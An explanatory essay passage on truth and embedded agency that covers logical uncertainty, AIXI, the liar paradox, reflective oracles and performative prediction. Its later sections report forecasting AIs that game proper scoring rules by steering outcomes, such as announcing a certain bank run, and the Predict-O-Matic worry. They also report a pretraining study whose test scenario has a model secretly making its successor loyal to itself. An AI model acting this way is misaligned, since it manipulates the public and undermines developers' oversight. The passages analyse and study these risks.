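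An agent might therefore hold a complete description of its world in a compressed form. For example, the formula 0.3 + 0.1x and a description of the ground outside the map are enough to specify all of Royce's maps. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a small agent could know the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of the universe, but be able to work out only roughly what follows from them. They call this ignorance logical uncertainty.

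Logical uncertainty fits badly with standard Bayesian reasoning, which assumes that an agent knows everything its beliefs imply. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can compute probabilities that agree with all the consequences of a rich enough mathematical theory. If an agent starts with probabilities that don't agree with those consequences and updates on each new proof, its credences can swing back and forth without settling. The old requirement is that nobody can make a sure profit by betting against the agent. One proposal, logical induction, relaxes this requirement to cover only bets that someone could work out quickly.

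These limits on what an agent can know don't undermine the definition of truth. Sally's belief that her marble is in the basket can be true even though it leaves out almost everything else, including Sally herself. The correspondence theory requires a true belief to match the part of the world it is about, and doesn't require anyone to hold a belief that matches the whole world. But no embedded agent could reach the ideal of having a credence of 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood.

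### An agent outside its world

Demski and Garrabrant explain embedded agency by contrasting two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, is much smaller than it, and is made of the same materials as the rest of it.

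AIXI, an idealised learning agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is like Alexei. It considers every program that could be producing what it observes, and starts out favouring shorter ones, as Yudkowsky did in his argument about the photon. It drops the programs its observations rule out, and takes the action with the highest expected reward according to those that remain.

AIXI considers only environments that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI. A world containing AIXI is therefore not among its hypotheses, so AIXI would have to learn about that world from hypotheses that are all false. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite how it chooses actions.

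An obvious fix is to make the agent predict its own actions along with its observations, as products of the same laws. Wyeth and Hutter examined this version in one of the simplest possible environments, where the agent picks 0 or 1 and then observes the digit it picked. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes permanently confident that the next observation will match its choice. But no program could generate such a sequence, and the agent might never produce one by its own choices. They also proved that the agent learns environments without randomness if we rescale its probabilities to always add up to 1.

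Even accurate self-knowledge can get in the way of a decision. Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. If it already knows that it will take the $5, it gives a probability of 0 to taking the $10, and the usual formula for the expected value of the $10 then divides 0 by 0. Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that relies on proofs. If it can prove a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it ends up with the $5:

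1. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".
2. If the agent finds a proof of S, it takes the $5 and gets $5.
3. S is then true. Its second half holds because the agent doesn't take the $10, and logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false.
4. So a proof of S would make S true, and the agent can prove that this is so.
5. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, anyone who can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true can also prove the statement. The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

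S is true, so the agent hasn't made a mistake about the facts. This is a difficulty for the idea that true beliefs about our options help us get what we want. Mary's belief about the way to the party helped her because she acted on it. The agent's belief about the $10 is true only because the agent never takes the $10. To choose well, it needed to know what would happen if it took the money, and S doesn't contain that information.

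### The liar and the contrary machine

If Royce's map had to be a photographic negative, with white ground drawn in black and black ground in white, every point except 1/3 would be as easy to colour as before. But the ground at 1/3 would have to be the opposite colour to itself, which is impossible however fine the pen.

A machine that predicts whether it will print 0 or 1, and then prints the other digit, has a similar problem. Its prediction is always wrong, however much memory it has. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of mapping an unfinished road whose builders will look at the map and lay the road to prove it wrong.

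These cases do not change the definition of truth. If the machine prints 1, it is true that it prints 1. An observer who keeps her forecast to herself can get it right, and only the machine's own forecast is bound to be wrong.

The liar paradox is more serious. Consider the sentence "this sentence is not true". By the T-schema, it is true if and only if it is not true. Tarski turned this puzzle into a theorem about languages. Suppose a language can describe its own sentences, for instance by numbering them, and has a predicate "True" that obeys the T-schema for every sentence in the language. With a device much like the self-copying instruction, we can construct a sentence G in this language for which

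G if and only if "G" is not True.

But the T-schema says that

"G" is True if and only if G.

Together, these imply that "G" is True if and only if it is not True. So a language this rich can't contain its own truth predicate.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes two standard responses to the liar paradox. The more popular one defines truth for each language only in a richer language, so nobody defines truth for the language they are speaking. The other treats sentences like the liar as neither true nor false. But then many harmless sentences about sentences also have no truth value, and there is no way to pick them out within the language.

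This obstacle affects the definition of truth. Yudkowsky introduced the T-schema as something that works for a whole language, but it fails for a language that can talk about its own truth. Correspondence theorists and deflationists both have to restrict it. The restriction is more uncomfortable for deflationists, who have only the schema to tell them which instances to leave out. A correspondence theorist can say that the liar sentence fails because there is nothing in the world for it to match, just as the point at 1/3 has nowhere outside the map to get its colour from. But the liar sentence states that it isn't true, so if it isn't, it seems to be true after all. Neither side has an easy answer, although both accounts still work for ordinary truths about snow and marbles.

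### A sentence about its own probability

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász used probabilities to look for a way around Tarski's theorem. They showed that although a language can't contain its own truth predicate, it can contain a symbol P for an ideal reasoner's credences in the language's sentences, including sentences about P.

We might want the reasoner to know its own credences exactly, so that it is certain that a credence lies between two values if and only if it does. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains why this is impossible. Take the sentence "my credence in this sentence is below 1". If the reasoner's credence in it is below 1, the reasoner is certain of that. But that is what the sentence says, so its credence in the sentence is 1, which is a contradiction. If its credence is 1, it is certain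 that its credence is below 1. It can be certain of this only if it is true, so its credence is below 1, which is again a contradiction.

The four researchers therefore kept only half of the requirement. For any sentence φ and any fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

To see how this helps, let H be the sentence "P(H) is less than 0.5" and try different values for P(H):

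- If P(H) is 0.4, the reasoner is certain that it lies between 0.3 and 0.5. H follows from this, so P(H) would have to be 1.
- If P(H) is 0.6, the reasoner is certain that it lies between 0.5 and 0.7. This rules out H, so P(H) would have to be 0.
- If P(H) is 0.5, the reasoner is certain that it lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and also between 0.4999 and 0.5001. However narrow the interval, it extends on both sides of 0.5, so the reasoner can remain undecided about H.

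The only consistent credence in H is 0.5. The reasoner can know its credence in H to any finite number of decimal places, but not exactly. If it knew the exact value, it would be certain that H is false, and its credence would drop to 0.

The researchers proved that suitable credences exist for every sentence at once. For each way of assigning credences, they considered the set of assignments that describe it correctly by the rule above. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one assignment belongs to its own set, and so describes itself correctly. The proof doesn't show how to compute such an assignment. The reasoner also can't be certain that its credences obey the rule in general, because that certainty would cause another contradiction.

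The paper concludes that Tarski's theorem is in some sense a product of demanding infinite precision. That seems right about a reasoner's knowledge of its own credences, but too strong about truth. H is the claim that P(H) is below 0.5. Since P(H) is exactly 0.5, anyone outside the system can see that H is false, but the reasoner can't find this out. H is therefore more like the contrary machine than like the liar, which has no stable truth value for anyone to discover. The method lets the reasoner describe its own map, but doesn't supply the truth predicate that Tarski ruled out.

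### Agents that predict themselves

Randomness can help the contrary machine too. A printer who can use grey can solve the problem at 1/3 in the negative of England. If s is how dark the ground is, from 0 for white to 1 for black, the map requires s = 1 − s, so s is 0.5. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano used a similar idea in their "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that programs can consult about how likely any program is to produce a given output, even if that program also consults the oracle.

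*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses a reflective oracle to check which of two symbols it is more likely to print, and then prints the other one. Any definite answer would be wrong, but the oracle may answer at random when the two probabilities are equal. If it gives each answer half the time, the program prints each symbol half the time, so the probabilities are equal and the random answers are consistent with them.

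This also solves a problem about agents predicting one another. Suppose two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If each tries to predict the other by running the other's program, the first program simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, and neither ever finishes. With a reflective oracle, each can get an answer without running the other's program. Wyeth and colleagues used such oracles to define a class of strategies that includes every strategy a computer could follow and the best strategies for players who are uncertain which members of the class their opponents are using. Such players can therefore have true hypotheses about each other. Wyeth and colleagues proved that, with a probability that approaches 1, one version of these players will come to play almost as well as possible against the others, even if nobody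 knows the rules at the start. An ordinary program can approximate the oracle more and more closely, but it can never compute how close the approximation is.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, apply the idea to agents that predict their own actions. AIXI treats the agent and its environment as two programs that exchange signals. In the new theory, each hypothesis is a single program, called a universe, that produces both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent's predictor averages over these universes, some of which contain agents that use the same predictor, so the predictor is defined partly in terms of itself. Meulemans and colleagues prove that at least one predictor fits this circular definition, and that its forecasts almost surely converge on the correct probabilities in every universe it averages over.

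An agent that is part of the world it models can use what it knows about itself as evidence about others. Suppose it must either cooperate with an exact copy of itself or betray it. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. An agent that treats its choice as separate from the world betrays its copy, while an embedded agent cooperates because it expects the copy to choose as it does.

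Both theories have limitations. In the version with the new predictor, Meulemans and colleagues have to give all the agents the same initial probabilities and let them plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Reflective oracles avoid both restrictions, but give arbitrary probabilities for programs that never finish. Most importantly, the agents in both theories need unlimited computing power, as Demski and Garrabrant had already pointed out for reflective oracles. The theories show that an agent can, without contradiction, predict a world that contains it, but they don't solve the problem that the agent is too small to hold a complete map of that world.

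### The view from nowhere

Gordon Worley thinks embedded agents should also give up the idea of a "view from nowhere", a description of the world that doesn't depend on any observer's position. In the discussion of *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, he compared people to pieces on a chessboard, who can see the board only from where they stand. The designer of a chess program can see the whole board from above, but nobody has that view of the universe. He said believing in such a view had confused his work on AI alignment, because it encouraged him to look to the universe itself, rather than to human values, for something an AI could be aligned with.

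One reader replied with an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. A large enough grid can contain a working computer, and so perhaps thinking inhabitants. Suppose one of them says there is a complete list of which cells are on at each moment, and another challenges her to recite it. She can't, because the list is too long to remember and she can observe only a small part of the grid. But she can describe some of its features, such as the rules it follows, which have predicted the result of every experiment so far. The other inhabitant insists that if she can't recite the list, there isn't one. The reader thought she was right and her critic was unreasonable.

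Worley objected that the example works only because we are outside the grid. The inhabitant has to infer the list from inside, and she could be wrong. The reader answered that this is a reason not to be completely certain, as with almost everything, but not a reason to think there is no list. Worley then agreed that an inhabitant could reconstruct such a description, though she could never be sure it was right, which is very close to the reader's own view.

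The reader's argument is stronger. Worley's objections concern how inhabitants learn about their world, but "this cell is on" is true if the cell is on, whether or not anyone can check. Truth requires only the cells, not the complete list. Losing the view from nowhere therefore limits what an agent can know without changing the definition of truth.

Worley's warning is more useful to people who build theories of agents, because they can easily start viewing the agent's world from outside without noticing. In 2012, Orseau and Ring proposed a theory in which the agent is just a group of binary digits inside the computation that runs its world. But they measured its intelligence by imagining a designer outside that world who chooses which agent to put there. Demski and Garrabrant want an account of good reasoning for agents that can't view their world from outside, as the designer does.

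The Game of Life may also make complete description look too simple, because its grid is already divided into cells. Our world may allow several complete descriptions that divide it up differently, as relativity allows two meanings of "mass", and each could be true in its own terms.

Finally, an inhabitant with a complete list might still not know everything she wants to know. Suppose the grid contains two exact copies of her, one on the left and one on the right, with identical surroundings. Each could memorise the whole list, if she had room, and still not know which copy she was. "I am the one on the left" is true when the left copy says it and false when the right copy does. The truth condition of such a sentence depends on who is speaking, but once we know the speaker, the cells determine whether it is true.

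## Beliefs that change what they describe

When a newspaper reports that a bank is likely to fail, worried customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The map-territory picture usually leaves out effects like this. The newspaper's forecast violates the assumption behind the shepherd's trust in his pebbles, that reality controlled his beliefs and not the other way around. It also violates the assumption, in the accuracy argument for consistent credences, that holding a credence doesn't affect how accurate it is.

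A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of an epidemic forecast that prompts drastic public health measures and later looks mistaken because the measures worked. Private beliefs can have effects too. Someone who is sure she will give up on a diet may stop trying.

### Forecasts and fixed points

Let p be the published probability of an event, and let f(p) be the event's chance once people know the forecast. The forecast is correct if

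p = f(p),

which makes p a fixed point of f.

Suppose a bank's customers stay calm if a newspaper puts the chance of the bank failing under 50 percent, and panic otherwise. The chance of failure is 5 percent if they stay calm and 95 percent if they panic. A published forecast of either 5 or 95 percent would therefore be correct, and any other would be wrong.

Now suppose another bank will probably fail without help, and the government rescues it only if the published risk reaches 50 percent. Then f is 0.9 for forecasts below 50 percent and 0.1 for all others, so only a forecast of 90 or 10 percent could be correct. But a forecast of 90 percent triggers the rescue and lowers the risk to 10 percent, and a forecast of 10 percent means no rescue, so the risk stays at 90 percent and no published forecast is correct.

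Forecasting a traffic jam can make it less likely without ruling it out. If drivers avoid a bridge in proportion to the forecast probability of a jam, p, the actual probability might be f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. Setting this equal to p gives 1.8p = 0.9, so 50 percent is the only correct forecast.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because public predictions can defeat themselves. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls the same year, showed that this was too pessimistic. A correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, without jumps, and stays within fixed limits.

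For a single probability, a graph of f(p) against p shows why. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the curve starts on or above the diagonal line f(p) = p at p = 0 and ends on or below it at p = 1. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. The curve for the rescued bank never meets it because it jumps from 0.9 to 0.1. If the government phased in its help as the forecast rose from 40 to 60 percent, so that the risk fell steadily from 0.9 to 0.1, a forecast of 50 percent would be correct. For forecasts of several quantities at once, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which generalises this argument.

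A correct forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that forecasters would need to know f, including how far the public will believe them. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that, in a model of a whole economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

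Perdomo shows that forecasters can get around jumps by choosing at random. Suppose the newspaper's forecast for the rescued bank is 49 percent half the time and 51 percent the other half. Banks in this position then fail 90 percent of the time after the lower forecast and 10 percent after the higher one, or half the time overall. Anyone who groups these forecasts as "about 50 percent" will find them perfectly calibrated. But a customer who knows which number the newspaper printed, and how the government responds, can predict failures much more accurately.

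### When matching the world isn't enough

The bank with nervous customers raises a different problem. "The bank will fail" is true if and only if the bank fails, as the T-schema requires. But a forecaster who wants only to match the world has no reason to prefer 5 percent to 95 percent, because whichever she publishes will be correct. Most people would publish 5 percent because they want the bank to survive, which is a good reason but has nothing to do with accuracy.

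The philosopher Hilary Greaves described similar cases for private credences in 2013. In one, a man has to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed, so any credence he has is correct. If his credence is p, his expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p). This is zero whether he is certain of success or certain of failure, so accuracy gives him no reason to prefer the belief that keeps him alive.

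In another of her cases, a woman can see a child playing in front of her, and ten more children, who can read her mind, are indoors. If she is certain that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten has a 0.5 chance of coming out. If she is certain that there isn't, all ten will come out. Believing her eyes brings no penalty for the first child, but the best she can do for the others is a credence of 0.5 in each, for an expected penalty of 2.5. Denying what she sees brings a penalty of 1, but she can then be certain and right about the other ten. If accuracy were all that mattered, she should deny that the child is there. This seems absurd, and it suggests that a belief should follow the evidence about its own subject, even when ignoring that evidence would make a person's beliefs more accurate overall.

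### Stable and optimal forecasts

The same problem arises in machine learning. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

When a model's predictions stop fitting the data, people usually retrain it on newer data. In the bridge example, this means replacing each forecast with the chance of a jam that it produced. Starting from 90 percent, the forecasts go to 18, 76, 30 and 66 percent, and eventually approach 50. For the rescued bank, they alternate between 90 and 10 percent forever. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a stable model if changes in the model affect the data weakly enough and the penalty for errors has a suitable shape.

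They distinguish two standards for a forecast. A forecast is stable if no other forecast has a lower expected penalty on the outcomes that the first one produces. It is optimal if it has the lowest expected penalty when each forecast is judged on the outcomes that it would produce. Under a strictly proper score, which normally rewards people for reporting their real credences, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, but the optimal forecast may not be a fixed point.

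One version of their example is a coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast, with f(p) = 0.475 + 0.25p. The stable forecast is about 63.3 percent, which is correct and has an expected Brier penalty of 0.232. A forecast of 70 percent raises the chance of heads to only 65 percent, so it is wrong, but its expected penalty is 0.230. The Brier formula shows why the wrong forecast does better. The expected penalty is

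(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

Near a fixed point, a small error adds very little to the first term because the error is squared. If the error also pushes the outcome closer to certainty, the second term falls by more than the first rises.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that every strictly proper score has this problem for some f. Under fairly mild assumptions about how f varies, the optimal forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. They also describe a newspaper's AI that predicts bank runs, where

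f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

This function has three fixed points, at 10, 60 and 90 percent. The table also shows the forecasts with the lowest penalty at each end of the scale.

| Forecast of a run | Actual chance of a run | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An AI that cared only about its Brier score would announce that a bank run was certain, which would make one very likely. If it cared only about its logarithmic score, it would also encourage a run, but it would forecast a probability of about 97 percent because that score penalizes misplaced certainty so heavily.

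If a forecast has only two possible outcomes and a limited influence on them, a specially designed score can make the error as small as anyone likes. But Oesterheld and colleagues show that such a score must make accuracy matter vastly more at some probabilities than at others, which makes it impractical. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can do this. In 948 random examples with five outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the optimal forecast under the Brier score and the true probabilities was about 0.1.

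They suggest training the AI to treat the outcome's probability as fixed while it adjusts the forecast. This removes the reward for steering the outcome and leads to fixed points, but which one the AI reaches depends on accidents such as where it starts. In the bank-run example, repeated retraining from just below 60 percent drifts down to 10, and from just above 60 percent it drifts up to 90. A stable forecast also isn't necessarily useful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which methods that look for stable models converge on the model with the highest expected penalty.

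### The Predict-O-Matic

Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a machine built only to make accurate predictions. Its makers come to worry that it could improve its record by choosing self-fulfilling predictions. The story also raises the possibility that people who bet on predictions will cause surprising events to profit from them.

Whether a real system would steer events depends on how people train it. If it learns only from records that predate its predictions, steering can't improve its score, so training doesn't directly reward steering. If engineers release many versions, score each by what happens after its predictions, and keep the best, they may select a version that steers.

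A system can also change the world without any pressure to do so. Suppose an app tells people each evening whether a restaurant will be lively or empty, and says "lively" as often as the restaurant was lively the month before. Everyone stays away when it says "empty", and the restaurant is lively nine times in ten when it says "lively". If the restaurant starts out lively on half its evenings, that share falls to 45 percent after a month and about 14 percent after a year. As the restaurant goes out of business, the app becomes more accurate, because it says "empty" more often and is always right when it does.

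### Do stories about bad AI make AI bad?

Language models learn from text that includes many predictions about AI, from science fiction to safety research. Some researchers suspect that models trained on text describing AI systems as deceptive or power-seeking will behave that way, an effect they call self-fulfilling misalignment. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this idea by training four models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion adjustable parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

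One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, such as news articles and film plots, which made up about 1 percent of the total. AI systems misbehaved in high-stakes situations in one model's artificial documents and behaved well in the other's.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful one. In one, the model designs its own successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's values instead of the developers'. The extra documents described situations like 2,671 of these. The researchers left the other 1,503 out of the documents to see whether any effect would spread to them. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

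| What the model read | Questions like those in the extra documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All four models then had the same further training to make them helpful and safe. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model initially trained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one whose initial training included text about well-behaved AI. Adding the good examples only near the end of the initial training gave most of the benefit. The good examples lowered average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

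The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones do harm. Adding documents about misbehaviour made no difference on the held-back questions, and after the further training, the model given those documents chose harmful actions less often than the model given ordinary text. The main evidence against ordinary text comes from the model trained on little text about AI. But the filter used for that model removed neutral and favourable discussion as well as gloomy predictions, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them mattered.

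The test also differs greatly from real conduct. Models chose between two written options, and they were too weak to carry out complicated plans. Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run of each kind, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. They also left out the reinforcement learning that leading companies now use. Their results are good evidence that training text about AI affects how a model predicts an AI assistant will act, but weaker evidence about what a capable model would do.

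### Ordinary causes

A commenter on *Why I Reject the Correspondence Theory of Truth* used markets to object to the map-territory picture. Traders' beliefs about the market help determine how it behaves, so there seems to be no independent reality for them to match. The commenter thought that talk of an external reality still made sense where beliefs only weakly affect what they describe.

A defender of the picture can reply that beliefs are part of the territory and have effects like anything else in it. Customers read that their bank will fail, believe it and queue to withdraw their money, and the bank runs out of cash. The same kind of process led from the untied shoelace to a belief about it, but here the belief is the cause. Causing a fact is also different from constituting it. If customers panic and the bank survives, their belief that it would fail was false, however many of them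 shared it.

The function f is part of the territory too. Perdomo and colleagues assume that it stays the same whatever model someone uses, so a forecaster can be right or wrong about it. A forecaster can therefore be right about the rescued bank, even though no unconditional public forecast is correct. Once the newspaper has published 90 percent, an editor who knows about the rescue can privately put the chance of failure at 10 percent and be right. The newspaper could also print a conditional forecast: "Without a rescue, the bank has a 90 percent chance of failing." That remains correct after the government has read it, just as an epidemic forecast can be right about what would have happened if nobody had acted.

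This reply succeeds as a defence of the definition of truth, but it doesn't restore the idea that a good forecaster only has to copy what is there. A forecast chosen for its effects is partly a command. "I'll finish the report by Friday" is often both a prediction and a decision. The speaker can make it true by working late, but she can't decide whether to work late by asking which prediction would be true, because that depends on what she decides.
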